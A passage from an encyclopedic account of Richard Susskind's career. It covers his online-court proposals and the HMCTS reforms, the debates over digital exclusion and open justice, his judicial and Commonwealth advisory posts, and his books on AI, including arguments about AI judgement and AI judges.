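| Tier | Who does the work | The tenant's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Online evaluation | The tenant, guided by software | The tenant answers questions, learns when a landlord may keep a deposit, and sees the options |
| Online facilitation | The two parties, with a mediator if needed | The landlord blames a stained carpet and offers £200; the mediator reads both accounts and suggests £300 |
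| Online judges | A judge | The landlord refuses; the judge studies the photographs and messages online, perhaps telephones both sides, and orders payment of £320 |

The judge's order would bind the landlord like any other court order. Susskind said in the Law Society of Scotland's *English small claims should be settled online, report claims* that most disputes would end in the first two tiers, without reaching a judge.

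In online evaluation, software does much the same job as the Latent Damage System did, but for a different kind of user. In 1990, the user was still expected to be a lawyer or someone legally informed. The tenant is neither, and has to decide alone whether a stain counts as ordinary wear. The other two tiers partly make up for this, since a mediator or judge will also look at the carpet.

Lord Dyson, then Master of the Rolls, endorsed the plan. According to Local Government Lawyer's *CJC report calls for online dispute resolution system*, the group suggested a pilot in 2015–16 and expected a full service in 2017. A sceptic in New Law Journal feared that only companies and institutions would still have lawyers, and pointed to the collapse of Rechtwijzer, the Dutch scheme that had inspired the British proposals. Susskind's preferred example was the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada. He told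 MPs that people had used its guidance tool more than 60,000 times and were very satisfied with it. This usage shows the public will use such a service, but satisfied users may still have received poor guidance.

### What the reform programme built

Lord Briggs took up the idea of an online court in his review of the civil courts, completed in 2016. HMCTS later cited Briggs and Susskind in support of its reforms. UKAuthority's *Online court plan kindles digital exclusion row* put the cost of the whole programme at £1 billion and reported that online procedures would replace physical hearings in most civil money claims, many tribunal cases and some criminal prosecutions.

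The online money claims service opened to the public in 2018 for claims of up to £10,000, rather than the £25,000 in Susskind's plan. He doubted that the value of a claim was the right test of eligibility. He told MPs that a low-value claim may raise a difficult point of law or a wider social issue, and that one of the parties may need particular help. He and Eisenberg reached a similar view of routine legal work two years later.

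His best evidence for the reforms was uncontested divorce. Courts used to send back 40 per cent of paper applications, but they sent back less than 1 per cent of those made with the online form. Lisa Wintersteiger, chief executive of the legal education charity Law for Life, replied that many of these applicants still had lawyers or other support. She also pointed out that the form did not flag possible domestic abuse, so victims might never learn that they could get legal aid.

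Jodie Blackstock, legal director of the law reform charity JUSTICE, welcomed modernisation but objected to how HMCTS was building the new system. Each stage had its own tests, but nobody had yet taken a case through from start to finish, as JUSTICE (2018) had recommended the year before. In its October 2019 report, the Justice Committee criticised poor Wi-Fi, unreliable video equipment and the lack of help for people with weak digital skills, according to IT Pro's *MoJ’s £1bn courts digitisation plans blighted by inadequate and unreliable systems*. The head of HMCTS did not think the committee's account was balanced.

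Susskind had warned MPs that the project would take 10, 15 or even 20 years, although his group had expected a full service in 2017. Parliament did not create a committee to write the rules for online procedure until 2022. In July 2025 Vos was still asking for help to get paper out of the county court, which handles most small money claims.

### A court as a service

In *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), Susskind answered the question from 1998 by arguing that a court is a service and need not be a place. The argument applies his contrast between process and outcome to judges. A tenant in a £400 dispute, for example, wants a fair and binding decision, and a courtroom is only one way to get it.

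He told the Lords committee that the book argues a public service must be available and proportionate to what is at stake, not that an online process is better than appearing before the finest judge in the land. He cited an OECD figure that only 46 per cent of people worldwide have access to lawyers and courts, fewer than have access to the internet. In his view, England runs a "Rolls-Royce" system that serves only a few people, so a less polished process could produce more justice overall, provided its decisions are fair.

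He was also willing to change how judges work. In small disputes, a judge could exchange messages with both sides and ask for whatever was missing, instead of waiting for each side to present its best case at a hearing. He borrowed the American judge Jerome Frank's distinction between the "fight" and "truth" theories of resolving disputes, and thought that finding the truth was "rather a good thing". Genn agreed that having judges ask for information could help people without lawyers, but had heard that it was slow and expensive.

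#### People without digital access

Susskind and his critics disagreed about how many people an online court would shut out. He reported that 90 per cent of British adults had recently used the internet and another 5 per cent had a child or grandchild who could use it for them, leaving 5 per cent with neither. Penelope Gibbs, director of the charity Transform Justice, cited Citizens Advice figures that 23 per cent of adults, and 46 per cent of the people who came to its offices for help, lacked basic digital skills. The two sets of figures measure different things, since someone who watches videos on a phone counts as an internet user but may be unable to set out a legal claim. The Citizens Advice clients are also more like the people who would need the court. Susskind accepted part of this, saying that ordinary literacy had always worried him more than digital literacy.

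He replied that people who struggle online usually struggle with the existing courts too, so the fair test was whether the reform improved on what they already had. He also said that those who needed help would get it by telephone or face to face, and that paper forms would remain. A few weeks later, Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, promised MPs that nobody without a lawyer would have to use a digital process.

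The help was slow to appear. Gibbs calculated that there had been 44 face-to-face meetings for more than 100,000 online cases, or about one for every 2,300. If even 5 per cent of those cases had involved someone who needed a meeting, there would have been 5,000. Some people got help by telephone, and those without internet were less likely to have started a case online. Susskind said that schemes abroad had also found surprisingly little demand. But he agreed that the help might be poorly delivered, and when an MP asked whether it was working, he said it was too early to know.

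Genn's version of the objection is harder to answer. She feared that people who could use the existing courts would lose that access, and said she was not comparing online courts with an ideal. Susskind's argument that the excluded are already excluded does not apply to these people. Keeping the paper route protects their access, as long as HMCTS staffs it properly.

#### Open justice

Anyone can walk into most courtrooms and watch. Gibbs told MPs that online processes were "black box" procedures, in which the public could see the beginning and the end but not how the decision was made. The public could not try the online form that some defendants were using to plead guilty to minor offences.

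Susskind replied that open justice is important but does not override everything else. He distinguished "real-time transparency", which lets people watch a case as it happens, from "information transparency", which lets them easily find out what cases there are, who is involved and how they end. Physical courts provide the first but are poor at the second, and online systems could reverse this. He told the Lords that some journalists had been able to attend two or three video hearings in a day, which had been impossible before.

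That example concerns remote hearings, which people can still watch. Susskind acknowledged that an online court, which has no hearing, was "a different matter", one he had dealt with elsewhere. Publishing the papers and the judge's reasons would answer much of the objection, but would also put the tenant's dispute with the landlord permanently on the web.

#### Evidence from the pandemic

Before 2020 there was little evidence on the quality of remote hearings. A 2010 government evaluation found that defendants who appeared by video from a police station received longer prison sentences, but few of them had lawyers, which might explain the difference. A 2018 trial of full video hearings in the tax tribunal went fairly well, although technical problems limited it to eight cases. Susskind admitted that he had been speculating for years, because there is "no evidence from the future".

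When the pandemic forced courts to experiment in 2020, Susskind founded Remote Courts Worldwide, a website where people in different countries could describe how their courts were coping. By June it had reports from more than 50 countries, including one from a magistrate who had dealt with a minor criminal matter online. The site helped courts copy each other's methods, but nobody could tell from these accounts whether the courts' decisions were as good as before.

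In England, a rapid review for the Civil Justice Council gathered the views of more than 1,000 lawyers, who were fairly positive. Susskind's early lessons were that video worked better than the telephone, judges needed more breaks, large bundles of documents were hard to handle, and lawyers and clients needed a private way to talk. Hearings with some people in the room and others on a screen raised doubts about fairness. Only a handful of people without lawyers responded, so the review provided the least information about the people whose access Susskind most wanted to widen.

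The barrister Lord Faulks told Susskind about a ten-day trial that depended on whether the witnesses were believable. It settled, partly because neither side felt confident about a remote hearing. Susskind answered that a face filling the screen can be easier to read than one across a courtroom, and that many lawyers abroad had been surprised by how well this worked. He stopped short of endorsing jury trials by video, which made him "very nervous".

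Genn pointed out that in some tribunals, people who chose a decision on the papers had long been much less likely to win than people who attended. This evidence bears most directly on online judging because an online court also decides from written material, so the tenant might do worse there than in a courtroom. Nobody knew why paper cases did worse. People with weak cases may be more likely to stay away, or a judge who meets the parties may draw out facts they left out of the papers. If the second explanation is right, a judge who can keep asking questions online would solve part of the problem. Susskind and Genn both asked HMCTS to collect the data that would settle the question, and Susskind wanted this research done with "the rigour of the clinical health trial".

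### The AI advisory group and the departure

In March 2019 Lord Burnett set up a group of ten, chaired by Susskind, to advise senior judges on artificial intelligence. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Lord Chief Justice announces AI Advisory Group* (2019), the group's remit covered the likely effect of AI on judges and courts, the training judges would need, and the most pressing legal, ethical, policy, cultural and economic questions. Burnett said that judges around the world had paid too little attention to the subject.

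The judicial members were Vos, Lady Justice Sharp, Mr Justice Birss and Lord Neuberger, a former president of the Supreme Court. Matthew Lavy, a barrister, and Orlando Conetta, head of innovation at Pinsent Masons, also joined. The Law Gazette noted that Conetta was not a solicitor, which left solicitors represented only indirectly. Vos later asked Susskind to chair another group, for the Civil Justice Council, on the future of civil justice through the 2020s.

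The judiciary announced Susskind's departure on 19 December 2023, less than three months after Dame Sue Carr became Lady Chief Justice. He told Legal IT Insider (*Professor Richard Susskind to step down as technology adviser to the LCJ*) that his 25th anniversary in the role seemed a good time to leave, that the top judges were now fully engaged with technology, and that he had other projects.

The 2015 report is a much likelier influence on the civil justice reforms than Susskind's 2019 book, since the government had announced its programme by 2016. The Law Gazette nevertheless reported that people saw the book as central to the thinking behind the reforms. Carr said that Susskind's advice had allowed the judiciary "always to keep pace with the most significant technological developments". That is generous to the courts, which were poorly equipped in 2020, though Susskind, as an adviser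 without a budget, could not have bought the equipment.

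## The Commonwealth post and public positions on AI since 2023

On 1 July 2024, six months after Susskind left the judicial post, Patricia Scotland, then Secretary-General of the Commonwealth, made him her Special Envoy for Justice and Artificial Intelligence. According to The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints Prof Richard Susskind Special Envoy for Justice and AI* (2024), he was to help the 56 member countries use AI to achieve equal access to justice for all by 2030, one of the aims of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goal 16. Scotland acknowledged that progress towards the goal was off track.

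The clearest public evidence of his work is a keynote he gave at the Secretariat on 24 March 2025. According to The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth Secretariat holds vital dialogue about AI and its impact* (2025), he told the audience that more had happened in AI in the last four years than in the previous 40, and then joined a discussion with Lord Neuberger. The Secretariat also runs a web page, *AI and access to justice*, which collects news and examples of AI in courts but does not mention Susskind. In February 2026, law ministers meeting in Fiji agreed that the Commonwealth should lead in developing shared principles and model frameworks for AI in justice, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association. That agreement is still a long way from equal access by 2030. It is also hard to say how much of the agreement is due to Susskind, because ministers had first asked the Secretariat to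 look into AI in 2022.

Scotland's term ended a week after the keynote, and Shirley Botchwey succeeded her on 1 April 2025, as Prothom Alo's *New Secretary-General Botchwey pledges to advance Commonwealth values in a divided world* reports. Susskind has very probably left the envoy post, but it is unclear when he left or whether Botchwey kept him on. The speakers' agency JLA now calls him a former envoy, and the publisher's biography for his book *The Future of Law* (2026) omits the post. The OECD's speaker biography for a 2025 event still gave him the title, but such biographies go out of date. The Commonwealth's own account of the March keynote, for example, called him the current adviser to the Lord Chief Justice 15 months after he had left that role.

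### *How to Think About AI*

In March 2025 Susskind published *How to Think About AI*, a short book for general readers. It extends his contrast between process and outcome from legal services to AI itself. Process-thinkers want to know how a system works, and outcome-thinkers what it achieves. His examples, as summarised in *Why some people get AI wrong* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2025), are the linguist Noam Chomsky, a process-thinker who thinks AI is basically worthless, and the American statesman Henry Kissinger, an outcome-thinker who was deeply impressed by it. The labels may not be obvious to readers, since the reviewer for The Critic reversed them.

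Susskind (2018) had already applied the contrast to advocates in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*. He argued that a robot's inability to deliver a closing speech doesn't matter in an online court, which has no speeches. He concluded that sorting a profession's work into tasks and asking which of them a machine could copy greatly understates what AI will take over. This directly challenges the method Remus and Levy had used the year before.

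In the same essay he conceded that some ways of working might be valuable for their own sake, but he struggled to think of an example and did not accept that courtrooms were one. He also accepted that a new system may need some of the old people and processes to keep it going, and that clients may want something other than what they need. He called these limits peripheral, but most objections to AI judges rest on the possibility that a process matters for its own sake.

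In the book, Susskind adds elimination to automation and innovation. Elimination means removing the problem that a job exists to solve. Polly Botsford, who reviewed the book for Legal Cheek, retells his example of the horse manure that filled city streets in the 1890s. The problem ended when cars replaced horses, without anyone inventing a machine to clear the manure. The panel at the Commonwealth keynote gave a legal equivalent, a self-driving car that cannot break the speed limit, so there is no speeding to prosecute.

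Susskind thinks professionals miss such possibilities because of "not-us thinking". In ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?*, he says that most people see what AI could do in other people's jobs but make an exception for their own. Cross, in his Law Gazette review *How to Think About AI*, adds that a little technical knowledge makes this exception easier to make, since a lawyer who has heard that AI merely predicts text can stop worrying. This explanation is believable and matches what lawyers used to tell Susskind after his talks. But it explains why people might be wrong without showing that they are, and the people with most to lose from a change are often also the ones who know the work best.

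He also warns against judging AI's long-term potential by its present faults. According to the book's Goodreads description, ChatGPT is only the latest development in AI, and technologies nobody has yet invented will matter far more in the 2030s. Critics of early language models would have benefited from this warning. But it is weak support for any particular forecast, because nobody can examine a system that does not exist, and most of the legal AI that people expected in 1990 to succeed within the decade did not.

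The book sets out six hypotheses about where AI may lead.

| Hypothesis | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Hype | The excitement proves to be a fad |
| Generative AI+ | Today's kind of system improves but does not match people at everything |
| AGI | Systems match people at all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Systems surpass people |
| Singularity | People and AI merge |
| AI evolution | AI develops towards taking over from humanity |

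Reviewers differ on which of these Susskind favours. According to The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025), he is unhappy with the other five and concentrates on AI evolution. Paul Morrison's review picks out AGI and quotes Susskind's advice to plan for its arrival "between 2030 and 2035". He may well hold both views, treating AGI as what to prepare for and AI evolution as a possible longer-term result.

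#### Risks and what governments should do

Botsford found the book darker than Susskind's earlier work. Susskind writes that he is "increasingly concerned and sometimes even scared" by the problems AI may cause. Morrison lists Susskind's seven kinds of risk: existential, catastrophic, political, socio-economic, unreliable performance, over-reliance and inaction. The last presumably covers the benefits people would miss by not using AI.

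The gravest possibility Susskind raises is that AI sidelines humanity. He places this in a history of communication that runs from speech through writing and print to an AI-enabled society. A transhuman age might follow, in which technology changes human beings themselves, and conceivably an age in which AI replaces them. According to The Critic, he thinks the genie is half out of the bottle and will stay that way for only about another decade.

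He therefore wants governments to regulate how people use AI, with laws made "in weeks rather than years". He also wants them to rethink intellectual property and create a new form of legal personality, so that AI systems can have their own rights and duties. Companies already have legal personality, which lets them own property and be sued. Cross also draws out a warning that process-thinkers will regulate current technology and miss what comes next. These proposals have drawbacks. Legislation is slow partly because the people it affects need time to object, and a developer might welcome a law that let victims sue the system instead of its maker.

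The harshest review came from Janet Abbate, a historian of computing. She concludes that the book is "full of contradictions", both distrustful and admiring of the technology industry, in a passage that Naughton (2026) quotes with approval in *Abbate on Susskind on AI*. She objects that Susskind treats regulation as the only form of human oversight and never asks whether someone other than giant corporations could control AI or design it differently. Outcome-thinking probably encourages this omission, because a reader who asks only what a system delivers has little reason to ask who built it and on what terms.

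### The 2026 edition and its forecast

In September 2026 Oxford University Press published a 30th anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*. Susskind explains in Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind’s THE FUTURE OF LAW* that it reprints the full 1996 text with a commentary on each chapter and an opening essay that brings together 45 years of his writing. The reviewer for the German legal news service beck-aktuell found the commentary self-critical and thought the central ideas had held up, although some predictions had not (*Rezension "The Future of Law"*, 2026).

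Susskind defines AGI as systems "as apparently capable as humans" at all tasks that need the full range of human cognitive skills. A system would meet this definition if its work matched a person's, whether or not it understood anything. According to Legal Futures, he thinks AGI would be the most significant technological advance in history and that people are "comprehensively ill-prepared" for it.

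His most concrete forecast is that by the early 2030s generative AI will be reliable for most practical purposes, and most systems will no longer need human supervision. He adds that a "human in the loop", someone who checks the output, would then be more likely to make the results worse. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, a reviewer who corrected half of the wrong ones and mistakenly changed 3 per cent of the right ones would, on average, add more errors than they removed if fewer than 57 answers were wrong to begin with.

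| | System that is 80% accurate | System that is 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 800 | 980 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 10 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 24 | 29 |
| Right after review | 876 | 961 |

The same reviewer improves the weaker system but makes the better one worse. This result depends on the reviewer checking everything with equal confidence. A reviewer who stepped in only when the system's confidence was low might still help. Counting errors also doesn't measure how serious they are, and one missed deadline can harm a client more than fifty clumsy sentences.

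Susskind is right about the pace of progress, but the evidence on legal work is patchy. Neuberger pointed out at the Commonwealth event that ChatGPT had passed the bar exam. But an exam supplies the facts, while a practising lawyer has to get them from a client who may not know which ones matter. At the other extreme, the barrister Lee (2026), in *Will AI Replace Lawyers?*, writes about a skeleton argument, which is supposed to be a brief outline of a party's case, that ran to 300 pages when produced with ChatGPT. The Commonwealth's web page links to a case in which a judge referred a lawyer to a disciplinary committee over fake citations from AI. These two episodes show what happens when people use AI carelessly. They are poor evidence of what a good system can do for a competent user now, and even weaker evidence of what one will do in 2032.

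Better evidence would show whether AI helps people with legal problems. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review by a Cambridge academic, which found that the justice system measures only AI's effect on efficiency. Without a baseline for today's systems, it will be difficult to say in the early 2030s whether Susskind was right.

Some senior lawyers expect human supervision of AI to last. Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, foresees a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who have trained without AI and supervise it, according to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*. Susskind similarly concedes that a new system may need to keep some of the old one. If Susskind's forecast is correct, though, there would be little need for the cadre's supervision by the time its youngest members qualified.

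In the short term, Susskind expects AI to speed up traditional practice, and he thinks many elite firms privately see it as a way to raise profits without changing their structure. In the long run, he expects people to handle their own legal affairs with AI, and the most successful legal businesses to be those that build the systems. The Law Society, which once accused him of bringing the profession into disrepute, now predicts something similar. Hilborne (2026), in *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system*, reports that the Law Society thinks AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could spot legal problems before the people affected do and pursue claims for them.

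### The argument about judgement

Lawyers often tell Susskind that no machine can exercise judgement. His answer in the 2026 edition develops the one he gave in Dublin, and has three premises:

- Judgement is the human means of handling uncertainty.
- What matters is the outcome, not the means.
- Machines can handle uncertainty, "manifestly and absolutely", because they learn from oceans of data while a person has only a small store of experience.

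Susskind says that asking whether a machine has judgement is a little like asking whether submarines can swim, and he concludes that the need for judgement will not protect lawyers.

A bakery, for example, might claim £60,000 in lost sales from a supplier that promised to deliver an oven "promptly" and took nine weeks. The supplier offers £25,000, and a trial would cost the bakery £10,000 that it could not recover. If the chance of winning is 60 per cent, suing is worth £26,000 on average (60 per cent of £60,000, less £10,000), slightly more than the offer. If the chance is 50 per cent, the average falls to £20,000 and the owner should probably settle.

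The argument is strong here. Much of the lawyer's judgement goes into estimating that percentage, the owner would gladly take a better estimate from a machine, and anyone can check a machine's estimates against what courts later decide. But "manifestly and absolutely" is too strong. Parties settle many disputes privately, so published judgments are an unusual sample to learn from, and a machine can't learn from them how this owner will come across as a witness. Handling uncertainty also means recognising what one does not know, which a system fails to do when it invents a precedent to fill a gap.

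Sentencing is a harder case for Susskind. Suppose a judge is sentencing a 20-year-old man for a first burglary. A system trained on thousands of records might predict better than the judge whether he will offend again. But even if the judge knew that he never would, she would still have to decide how much weight to give the victim's distress and the offender's remorse and age. No further fact would settle this, so her judgement involves weighing these things against each other as well as coping with uncertainty.

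A machine could instead predict the sentence that most judges would pass. Its accuracy would show how well it imitates judges, including their mistakes, but no later event reveals the correct sentence as a trial reveals who wins the bakery's claim. It is also unclear whose outcome should count, because the burglar, the victim and the public want different things, and some of them may want a person to be accountable for the decision.

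Susskind accepts part of this. He writes that criminal law might be different, but only because society may regard human involvement as "intrinsically important". This is a real concession, since in 2018 he could hardly think of a process in which human involvement mattered in itself. It is also hard to limit to criminal law, because a parent who may lose custody of a child could care just as much that a person decides. Yet he expects family law to draw on "affective computing", meaning systems that detect and even express human-like emotions.

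His conclusion about lawyers could still be right despite all this, because a rule that only people may pass sentence would protect judges but would not stop the burglar from preparing his plea in mitigation with AI.

### The case against AI judges

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, accepts AI as a tool for managing and summarising large volumes of material but argues that it should never replace human judges (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). The judiciary's official position is less categorical. In October 2026 the incoming Master of the Rolls, Lord Justice Birss, who had been a member of Susskind's AI advisory group, promised a "cautious but positive" approach (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

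One argument for Sumption's view concerns the reasons judges give for their decisions. Senior judges quoted in Village, an Irish magazine, want the losing party to be able to understand why they lost, and describe meeting after a case to discuss what each of them thinks and why. A language model can also produce an explanation, often a clear one. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a paper on legal philosophy, argues that the model's decision would still lack a legal basis, even if nobody could tell it from a judge's. The model predicts the document that a judge would have written. If it writes that a burglar's remorse justifies a shorter sentence, it does so because the words fit a pattern, not because the remorse persuaded it.

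One reply is that judges' stated reasons may not be their actual ones. American legal realists, including Jerome Frank, whose work Susskind has drawn on for another point, argued long ago that judges often reach a result by hunch and justify it afterwards. If so, human judges compare less favourably with machines than the paper suggests. But a judge who cannot justify a decision in writing can still change it, and an appeal court can test the stated reasons whatever the motive was. A machine's reasons could be tested on appeal too. The realist reply therefore weakens the claim that a machine's decision can never count as a legal one, but there is still a good case for human judges where someone has to take responsibility.

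Responsibility is a problem for lawyers as well. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) discusses what happens when lawyers remain personally answerable for judgements they may not have reasoned through themselves. If most systems run unsupervised, as Susskind forecasts, there might be no such lawyer to blame. His proposal for legal personality could make the system itself legally responsible, but it could pay compensation only if someone had given it money or insurance. The problem is more fundamental for judges. King's E-Lab's *‘Judement is Turned Backwards and Justice Standeth Afar Off’* bases the authority of a judgment on human conscience, moral agency and the social contract, and greater accuracy does not improve any of these.

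In the American Arbitration Association interview, Susskind prefers to ask whether governments or markets will create AI-based alternatives that are faster, cheaper and more trusted than courts. He points out that many people already lack access to legal services. For them, the realistic alternative to a machine is no help at all, so comparing the machine with a wise and careful judge is irrelevant.

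This is a strong argument for AI advice, which a tenant can ignore. It is weaker for binding decisions, because a wrong order to leave a flat is worse than no order. Consent might make binding decisions easier to justify. Neuberger told the Commonwealth audience that people may one day choose AI over judges, though probably not yet, and arbitration already lets parties choose who decides their dispute. But consent would do little to protect a tenant whose landlord had written the AI into the lease.
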